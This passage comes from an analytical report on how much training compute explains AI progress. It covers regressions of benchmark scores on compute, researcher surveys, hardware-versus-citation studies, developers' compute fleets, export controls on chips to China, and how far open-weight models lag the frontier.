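Epoch AI also infers compute from benchmarks when it has no better evidence, and in its guide it advises researchers to exclude these values from any analysis of benchmarks and compute. Its figure of 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4.5 was inferred this way. Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, the inferred value was 4.6 times too high.

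The next table shows how the frontier result changes with different figures for GPT-4.5. It also uses a second slope, which Mertens and colleagues found for the more compute-intensive half of the major developers' models, 61 in all. In that group, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 61%.

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of improvement from compute, slope 0.79 | Share, slope 0.47 |
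|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | Mertens and colleagues | 5,000× | 115% | 68% |
| 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Hardware, upper end | 830× | 91% | 54% |
| 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Hardware, lower end | 120× | 64% | 38% |
| 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Epoch AI, from benchmarks | 76× | 58% | 35% |

These shares are rough, because correcting the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slopes. Errors in the compute figures may have made the lower slope too low, since random errors in an input tend to make its effect look smaller.

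Based on the hardware estimates, compute accounts for between 40% and 90% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The study's model-specific value of −1.3 for GPT-4.5 means that it performed much worse than expected from the compute it was assumed to have used. This shortfall almost disappears if the calculation uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the main slope.

The developer terms capture only advantages that stay constant, so some of the share still attributed to compute may belong to staff and data, which tend to grow along with it. A forecaster can still use the pattern if it continues. Among models from the same developer and period, those with more training compute tend to score higher, contrary to the strong skeptical claim. The weak claim is better supported, since slopes of 0.79 and 0.47 give quite different predictions for the same compute figure.

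### One exam and few reasoning models

These results come from a single multiple-choice exam, on which GPT-4.5 had little room left to improve. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier, at about three quarters. Shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the efficiency gap between models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Total training compute becomes a weaker predictor of a particular skill as a developer targets that skill more.

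The 7.5-fold gain is less reliable than it appears. Relative to the first period, the release-date term is 0.70 in the second period and 0.69 in the third, so all the estimated progress falls between the first two periods. Methods are unlikely to have stopped improving in mid-2024, so a changing mix of models on the leaderboard seems a more likely explanation. Among the 122 models from major developers, the term is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but among the larger half of those models it implies a gain of about 50-fold.

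Efficiency gains are easier to see in small models. In January 2023, reaching a score of at least 15% took 10<sup>23.1</sup> FLOP, the compute used to train Google's Flan UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached it with 10<sup>21.4</sup> FLOP, a fiftieth as much. Mertens and colleagues attribute this drop about equally to shared progress and secret sauce. With small developers included, the drop is 8,000-fold. But Minitron 4B is a cut-down version of a larger Nvidia model, and its compute figure corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens of training, which suggests that the figure leaves out the compute used to train the original. If so, part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from compute that Nvidia had already used on the larger model.

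For anyone forecasting from 2026 onwards, the most serious limit is that the sample ends in March 2025, before most large-scale reinforcement learning. It also leaves out reasoning models, because their developers don't publish how much inference compute the models use. When Mertens and colleagues put back the ten reasoning models in the data, including OpenAI's o1, compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier, but by a smaller margin.

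### Earlier decompositions

The best-known earlier estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a 22,000-fold saving in compute from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. The 7.5-fold gain covers roughly nineteen months, from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. The two rates are fairly close, considering that the first is based on how well models predict text and the second on how well they answer exam questions after fine-tuning. Both rates depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the evidence on transformers makes doubtful.

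In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from older fields on how much computing power programs used and how well they performed. They found that computing power explained 49 to 94% of the improvement, depending on the field.

| Field | Improvement that goes with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points |
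| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather prediction | Three-day forecasts better by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of accuracy |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Drilling success rate up by 43 percentage points |

In each field, performance rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in computing power, as it does in the language-model regression. Elo ratings are also based on odds, with a 400-point lead meaning odds of ten to one, so the chess result can be converted directly. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by four, compared with 2.2 on MMLU-Pro, and raises a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 80%. The comparison isn't exact, because chess programs use their computing power to search for moves during the game, which is closer to inference compute than to training compute.

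Oil exploration is a warning for forecasters because computing power there could grow rapidly without any improvement in drilling results. At a constant level of computing power, BP's drilling success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells ran out. The company needed ten times the computing power about every three years just to keep that rate steady.

For chess, Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in ratings to computing power and the other 12% to everything else, such as algorithmic improvement that didn't depend on hardware. But programmers also improved their methods over those six decades, and some of the 88% may be due to those improvements. Better methods must have contributed a lot, because Thompson and colleagues cite a study that found a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at Garry Kasparov's level,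 several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached that level with vastly more hardware.

Even so, the relationship was good enough to plan with. When the Deep Blue team estimated how much hardware it needed to beat Kasparov, it assumed 200 Elo points for each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 that Thompson and colleagues later found. The team had an unusually good basis for a compute forecast because the rules of chess don't change, ratings measure exactly the skill in question, and the engineers knew their own machine's speed.

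### Training compute as a trade secret

Forecasters are losing access to reliable estimates of the compute used to train leading language models. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably been trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. It had high-precision estimates for nine of them, none of which came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no estimate. Epoch doesn't infer training compute from the scores of reasoning models, because those scores also depend on the compute the models use while answering.

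The remaining numbers can be very rough. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. At the main slope, a 31-fold error corresponds to 1.2 log-odds, almost half the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

Most public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 concern their size. By June 2026, *Models Table* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 10 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 4.8 at 5 trillion, and GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3 trillion each. Such estimates can change substantially. In autumn 2025, the public table listed GPT-5 at 300 billion parameters and Grok 4 at 600 billion, but it later listed both at 3 trillion. xAI's chief executive disclosed that size for Grok 4 in November 2025. Alan Thompson writes that he had estimated 3 trillion since July, but the public table from that autumn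 does not show that estimate.

Alan Thompson describes another method, which Bojie Li of the company Pine AI tried in April 2026. Li estimated a model's size by testing how many facts it could recall and comparing its score with those of 89 open models of known size. His estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, so the 3 trillion in *Models Table* falls just outside the interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, both methods give around 5 trillion.

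Even a correct model size isn't enough to calculate training compute, which also depends on how many parameters are active and how many tokens the model was trained on. The paid version of Thompson's table includes compute estimates, and he mentions one for Claude Mythos that he expects to revise. But these estimates combine several guesses, some based on benchmark scores, so a regression that used them would be circular in the same way as the "secret sauce" one.

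Training compute can still be calculated for open models. According to Thompson's figures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute. This is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4 and roughly a quarter of its estimate for GPT-4o. Yet on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 90.1% and GPT-4o 53.6%. This calculation leaves out much of the compute for reinforcement learning and all the compute for inference, so the improvement isn't purely a gain in efficiency. Still, applying the slope from 2022 to 2025 to these compute figures would have predicted that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would perform worse than GPT-4o.

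A study limited to open models would also miss most of the frontier, where compute mattered most in the earlier comparison. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI counts only models whose compute it can estimate, so growing secrecy could make the projection fail even if companies trained that many models.

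Much of Epoch AI's newest work follows chip sales, data centres and company spending, which outsiders can still observe. These data can give an upper bound on a training run's compute, as the size of OpenAI's cluster does for GPT-4.5, but they don't show how much compute the company used. To extend their regression to reasoning models, Mertens and colleagues would need figures for inference compute, which for closed models would have to come from the developers.

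## Surveys and publication records of research groups

The leading developers keep their training compute secret, but thousands of smaller groups publish papers, and some of their members answer surveys. These groups' hardware matters most if Garfinkel's second possibility is right and progress depends on the compute that talented researchers typically have. Many of the groups are at universities, which have fallen behind industry in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that industry's share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A forecaster who thinks progress depends on ordinary groups would want to know how much more they would achieve with better hardware.

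### The 2022 survey

A survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) comes closest to an answer. In June and July 2022, CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States, drawing names from two lists. The first had 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while at an American institution. Most were academics, so CSET added a second list of 3,894 people from industry, found through LinkedIn.

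The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. If CSET invited everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% replied, and those who did may not be typical. Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

Two publications use data from the survey, so they can't confirm each other. *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser, Gelles and colleagues, 2023), CSET's own report, counts more than 400 researchers, which fits the 410 who finished the survey. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper, counts more than 500 because it includes partial responses. CSET also collected 47 responses through its networks and left them out of the analysis, but reports that including them changes none of the core results.

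In the survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project. Only 52% gave that rating to large amounts of compute, and 51% to unique data. The comparison favours talent, because almost anyone would call skill important to their best work, while "large amounts" of compute is a higher bar.

Another question is harder to dismiss because respondents had to choose one priority. If the budget of their current or latest project doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would first buy compute, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

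Respondents also reported that over the past two years they had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. In that period, 43% had never rejected a project because of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one because they didn't have enough compute.

Respondents also answered questions about what drives progress across the field. The table shows the share who strongly agreed that each factor had driven the past decade's progress, or would drive the next decade's.

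| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Survey respondents rated each of the five factors separately and could strongly agree with all of them. Those who did not strongly agree about compute may still have agreed. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the survey, nevertheless presents the 59% and 40% as the shares who considered compute the main driver.

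The summary also quotes the CSET report's caution that researchers tend to find progress through computing power alone less interesting than progress that needs their own creativity. Their faith in algorithms may therefore partly reflect what they enjoy doing.

Earlier surveys gave mixed results. Gelles and colleagues cite one from 2016 that ranked some algorithmic approaches above computing hardware as contributors to human-level AI, and ranked data below both. In another, from 2019, most experts predicted that unlimited compute would increase progress by at least 50%. That result is compatible with CSET's, because someone can prefer to spend the next dollar on staff and still expect a huge increase in compute to speed up progress substantially.

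### Researchers who had adapted to scarcity

Respondents who used the most compute worried most about not having enough in the future, and the academics among them worried more than any other group. Heavy users were also more likely to have changed plans because they lacked compute, and to believe that compute drives progress.

Part of the reason is that people choose research they can do with the compute they have. AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), an interview with Gelles and Kinoshita, explains their findings mainly by the fact that academics with little compute had already settled into topics that didn't need much. One respondent described deliberately choosing projects that a shortage of compute wouldn't block, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them.

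The survey measured how limited by compute people felt after they had chosen their topics, which restricts what it can show about the effect of compute. For example, a group might have given up on training language models in 2019 because it had only four graphics chips, and studied grammar instead. In 2022 its members could truthfully say that compute wasn't holding back their work, although a thousand more chips might have led them to do entirely different work.

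The comparison between universities and companies has a similar weakness, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. Academics reported spending less on compute than industry researchers, but there was no clear difference in GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have had slower chips. Academics were also more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

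Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute constrains work on the largest models, but that this affects only a small minority of researchers. The majority's answers matter most for a policy meant to help the whole field, but a forecast of what the best systems will be able to do should give more weight to the minority, because they build those systems. OpenAI's spending on compute grew faster than its staff, which also suggests that its priorities differ from those of the typical respondent.

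In a 2023 opinion piece for The Hill, *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, Musser argued for looking at the whole field. He pointed out that most charts of rapidly growing compute come from a single database of "notable" models. About 75% of the 25 latest entries with compute figures were language models, but far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers worked on language modelling. The charts therefore showed growth within one sub-topic. He was right, but this makes the charts misleading only for forecasts of AI research as a whole, not for forecasts about general-purpose language models.

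### Surveys since ChatGPT

CSET finished its survey four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and research on *foundation models*, large models that people can adapt to many tasks, has grown greatly since then. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that papers on these models rose from 2% of accepted papers in 2022 to 35% in 2024 at the conferences they studied. Many researchers who could ignore large models at the time of CSET's survey now work on them.

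The CSET survey has no good replacement. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes a much larger survey, in which University College London polled 4,260 researchers in summer 2024, but that survey is about the effect of AI on society.

Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors between September and December 2024, recruiting them through university mailing lists and social media. They asked about the hardware, staff and money used for particular papers. The typical project had four contributors and lasted about four months. The answers show what people used, but not what they would have done with more resources.

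The number of researchers working on large models can grow without more of them needing large clusters. Of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, 13% dealt mainly with pretraining, which used significantly more chips than other work. Nearly half studied inference, and 36% adapted or analysed models after pretraining. A group can do much of this work with open models that a company has trained, so it benefits from compute that isn't in its own budget.

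### Hardware and citations

Publication records avoid the problem of asking people what limits them. Researchers can instead check whether papers that used more hardware had more influence.

Hao and colleagues collected 6,517 papers published at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used a language model to extract hardware details from the text. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs, and more strongly with total peak speed. These correlations are not adjusted for a paper's age, topic or authors. A paper from 2022 had two more years to collect citations than one from 2024, and a famous company's papers may attract readers whatever hardware they used.

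The paper also states that greater access to GPUs was associated with higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences. However, only ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so the data can support this claim only for that conference. Rejected ICLR papers used less hardware on average and had smaller teams, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examining 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. For each paper with enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs in the largest hardware set-up it described by the peak speed of each GPU.

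Hardware was far more concentrated than citations or awards. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the highest peak hardware speed had 84 to 90% of the total hardware, but only 27 to 32% of the citations and 20 to 33% of the awards. In that fifth, 14.5% of papers were among the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the other papers.

Chen and colleagues then adjusted for conference, year, topic, team size and number of organisations. Their main outcome was a paper's citation percentile among papers on the same topic from the same year. The table shows how several outcomes change with ten times the total peak speed, ten times as many GPUs, and a switch to newer chips (Nvidia's Ampere generation or later). An asterisk marks results that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

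| Outcome | Ten times the total speed | Ten times the GPUs | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation percentile, same topic and year | +3.5 points | +4.6 points | +4.2 points |
| Citation percentile, broader comparison group | +1.3 points* | +2.0 points* | +2.0 points* |
| Expected number of citations | +61% | +69% | +31% |
| Chance of being in the most-cited tenth | +3.8 points | +4.4 points | +2.2 points* |
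| Chance of an award | +0.9 points* | +1.3 points | −0.3 points* |

On the main measure, ten times the hardware raises a paper from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Adding total speed to the model raised the share of variation it explains (R²) by only 0.42 percentage points.

Hardware can still matter despite that small R², because citations depend on so much else, including luck, that even a real cause can explain little of the difference between individual papers. A paper's baseline chance of reaching the most-cited tenth is about 10%, so an extra 3.8 percentage points is a sizeable improvement. R² matters for predicting which paper will succeed, but the slope matters more for predicting the average of a thousand papers, because much of the luck averages out.

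A 61% rise in expected citations is compatible with a gain of only 3.5 percentile points because the two measures treat very successful papers differently. A paper that goes from 500 citations to 5,000 may rise by only one percentile, but it adds 4,500 citations to the total. More hardware may improve the odds of a major success more than it improves the typical paper. If progress comes mostly from a few breakthroughs, the typical paper's percentile would then understate the value of compute.

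### Chip count or total speed

The two studies seem to disagree about which hardware feature matters. Hao and colleagues found that total peak speed tracked citations better than the number of GPUs did. Chen and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was more consistently associated with influence than newer chips were.

Total speed is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. Hao and colleagues compared total speed with one of these two factors, while Chen and colleagues compared the two factors with each other.

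Suppose one group has eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips and another has four newer A100s. A V100 has a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second and an A100 about 312 trillion. The first group has twice as many chips, but the second has more total speed, 1,248 trillion against 1,000 trillion. If total speed helps rather than the number of chips, ranking these groups by chip count will put them in the wrong order, as the pattern in the first study would suggest. In that case, more chips should help when their type stays fixed, and newer chips should help when their number stays fixed. Both do on the second study's main measure.

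The adjustments differ as well. Chen and colleagues compared papers from the same year, which leaves less variation in chip speed to study, because new chips spread through the whole field over a few years and chip speed varies a lot between a 2022 paper and a 2024 one. They used each chip's peak speed to calculate total speed, but when they separated the number of chips from their quality, they measured quality only by whether the chips were of a newer or older generation. They warn against ranking the two effects by size, since a tenfold increase in the number of chips isn't comparable to a change of generation.

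### What the records leave out

Neither team accounted for how long the chips ran when comparing hardware with citations. A paper would list the same hardware whether an eight-chip machine ran for an afternoon or for six months. Hao and colleagues asked about running time in their survey, and authors gave GPU-hours for 281 of 312 papers, but the citation comparison used only the number of chips and their peak speed. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers that reported GPUs and found some indication of actual use in only 92, in forms too varied to compare.

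Many papers don't describe their hardware. Only 38.5% of those in the language-processing study gave both the type and number of GPUs, although the share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Hao and colleagues found the number of GPUs in only about a sixth of the papers they examined. When they compared 140 papers with the authors' own accounts, they found that 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated and 15% had used fewer. Some had not counted the GPUs used for experiments that were left out of the final version. Researchers who use a company's model over the internet may report no hardware, even though the company needed a great deal to train the model.

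Groups with more hardware also tend to have other advantages. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that real salaries in universities are flat or falling while outside offers are rising beyond what most universities can match, so the same employers can buy the hardware and hire the people. When Chen and colleagues accounted for the authors' citation histories, their institutions' visibility and similar details, the gain from ten times the hardware fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points in the papers with complete data. The remaining gain could still come from differences they couldn't observe. The cause is less important for prediction, but a forecaster who already knows the authors' records learns even less from their hardware.

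The biggest difficulty is that *scholarly influence*, meaning how much other researchers use and cite a work, is different from *capability*, meaning what AI systems can do. A paper that exposes a flaw in a popular benchmark may receive hundreds of citations without improving any model. An unpublished training method at OpenAI may receive no citations even if it improves a model used by millions. Barnett's catalogue of innovations also omits unpublished methods, but it does list techniques that developers put into working models.

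Conferences sometimes choose to accept papers without evidence that their methods work at large scale. COLM, a conference on language modelling, asks its reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute. It acknowledges that some small-scale results will fail in larger models, but asks the programme committee to take that risk. This is a sensible way to find good ideas, but a paper can therefore succeed before anyone knows whether its method works at the scale of a leading model.

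Citation percentiles also can't show whether the field is advancing, because they only rank papers against each other. The median peak speed in the papers that Chen and colleagues could measure rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025. If this had made every group's models ten times better, the average paper would still be at the 50th percentile. Awards have much the same problem, since conferences don't give out proportionally more of them when research improves. Hardware could therefore be weakly linked to rank even if the field's total compute were strongly linked to its progress.

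For a forecaster choosing among groups, these records support the weak skeptical claim, since a group's hardware is a poor guide to which of its papers will be influential. They don't support the strong claim, because the association is small but mostly positive, and because most forecasts of AI progress are about outcomes other than influence within a year and topic. The range of hardware is also narrow. In 2025, 88% of papers that stated their number of GPUs used eight or fewer, while OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on at least 40,000.

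## Companies and countries with unequal compute

If compute decides how fast AI progresses, the groups with the most of it should usually have the best models. The differences in compute are large enough to test this, because a few developers each have the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google owns the most, around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. But Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, and none of the three is among the five developers that probably had the most compute to use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

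A list of the largest data centres can also leave out who uses the chips. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the most computing capacity of any site, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. SpaceXAI's parent company also rents capacity to Google.

Most of Colossus 2 is also new. It had the equivalent of 278,000 H100s at the start of 2026, 556,000 in April and 1.1 million from June, so most of its chips can't have contributed to any model released before the summer.

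Colossus 2 is no longer the largest AI data center by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the order of the top two could easily be reversed. The power of a single site is also a poor guide to a company's total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1,900 megawatts across all its sites, while Colossus 2 had 239.

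### Compute and capability at five developers

A better measure is the compute that each developer can use, wherever the chips are. Epoch AI estimates this, excluding compute that a parent company rents to outsiders, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The table shows these estimates alongside the score of one leading model from each developer. All the scores come from the May 2026 edition of the ECI that Epoch AI used to compare open and closed models.

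| Developer | Compute used, Dec. 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr. 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb. 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Claude Opus 4.7 | Apr. 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Muse Spark | Apr. 2026 | 155.1 |
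| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 |

Grok 4 is much older than the other models, so its low score is weak evidence about SpaceXAI's position in 2026. When Grok 4 came out, it was level with the best model then available, OpenAI's o3, which scores 147.3.

The other four developers rank in the same order on compute and capability, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The models that the top three released in late 2025 also follow this order: GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2, Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 149.9.

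This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the compute intervals overlap so much that the true order could be different. The score intervals also overlap: 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 151.5 to 163.7 for Muse Spark. The order also depends on the index and the month. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists scores from June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 60, although six months earlier Anthropic had used only about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI.

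Capability also leads to more compute, because a good model attracts customers whose money pays for chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic moved to secure more compute because demand for its models was growing fast. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, while OpenAI plans to roughly triple its own in 2026. The match in the table could therefore arise even if good models lead to large fleets more than the reverse. A forecaster can still use the match, but shouldn't assume that a company can move up the list by buying more compute.

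### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Single training runs give the skeptic better cases than company totals do. To compare them, it helps to know how the index works. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, using a different numerical scale. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

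C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together gives every model a value of C, even if some of them have no tests in common.

On this scale GPT-4.5 gets 2.09, Grok 4 gets 2.51 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The best available models had been improving by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was a full year's progress ahead of GPT-4.5. OpenAI released it only six months later and probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's dataset gives GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and on the hardware estimates GPT-4.5 used between 1.5 and 11 times as much. (Epoch AI's older figure for GPT-4.5, inferred from benchmarks, would make the two about equal.)

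Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024. Until then, most developers had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new techniques let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match what had taken $200 million of pretraining with the same post-training budget. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

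OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5. But larger models take longer to run in the practice environments that reinforcement learning needs, so the experiments would have taken more time and compute, and OpenAI was in a hurry. Epoch AI analyst Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Ho and colleagues list Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and give it a score of 1.97, below GPT-4.5, so the problem You described was with coding rather than overall ability.

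Post-training can't stay a small part of total training compute for long. One estimate is that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. This is why Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Ranking models by training compute can therefore fail badly for a year or so after a new method appears and work better afterwards.

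Grok 4 is a different sort of case, because xAI used reasoning techniques too. Epoch AI gives it 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 7.6 times as much as GPT-5. Ho and colleagues provide a way to judge how much of an advantage this should have been. For models trained with one recipe, they assume that

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute and b is the quality of the method. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, with an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 to capability. With equally good methods, Grok 4 would have been 0.34 ahead of GPT-5. It was 0.14 behind. GPT-5 must therefore have got about 17 times as much out of each operation (between 15 and 24 times across the three values of k).

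Epoch AI rates both compute figures "speculative," its lowest grade, so they could be wrong by enough to overturn this result. But the wider pattern doesn't depend on one pair of models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, they would have become about 56 times larger over the same period. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat its rivals. A chart of the largest runs would therefore have poorly reflected what the leading developers were doing.

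### DeepSeek and the export controls

A cleaner test would restrict some developers' access to chips for reasons unrelated to the developers' ability. US export controls are fairly close to such a test. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a less powerful chip that DeepSeek used to train V3, and the US government banned its sale to China a year after the first restrictions.

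Chinese companies make their own chips, but far fewer and weaker ones. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). This is 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, although the site has 18% as much power and cost 18% as much.

Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total compute output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

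The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Many people took this for the full price of building a leading model, which would suggest that unequal compute hardly matters. But the figure excludes staff and DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. At MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose stock-market filings Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up 12 to 23% of R&D compute spending. The same shares at DeepSeek would put its R&D compute spending at $25 to $45 million for the period. That is several times the cost of the final run, though still far less than the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

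When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. DeepSeek said it planned to use more compute for pretraining.

V3.2 and its Chinese rivals nevertheless did very well for their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. It scored 148.2 on the ECI, while Grok 4 scored 147.4 with 86 times as much compute and GPT-5 scored 150.0 with 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out about half a year after both. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, with a very wide range of 1 to 50, so half a year would account for a factor of only about 2.4.

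### How far behind the frontier

Most of the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now come from China. From January to May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed model on the ECI by an average of four months, or 8 points. The four-month estimate is generous to open models, because Epoch AI counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

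Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a visual test in which models answer questions about photographs of furniture assembly.

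| Test | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Best open-weight model, average for Jan. to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
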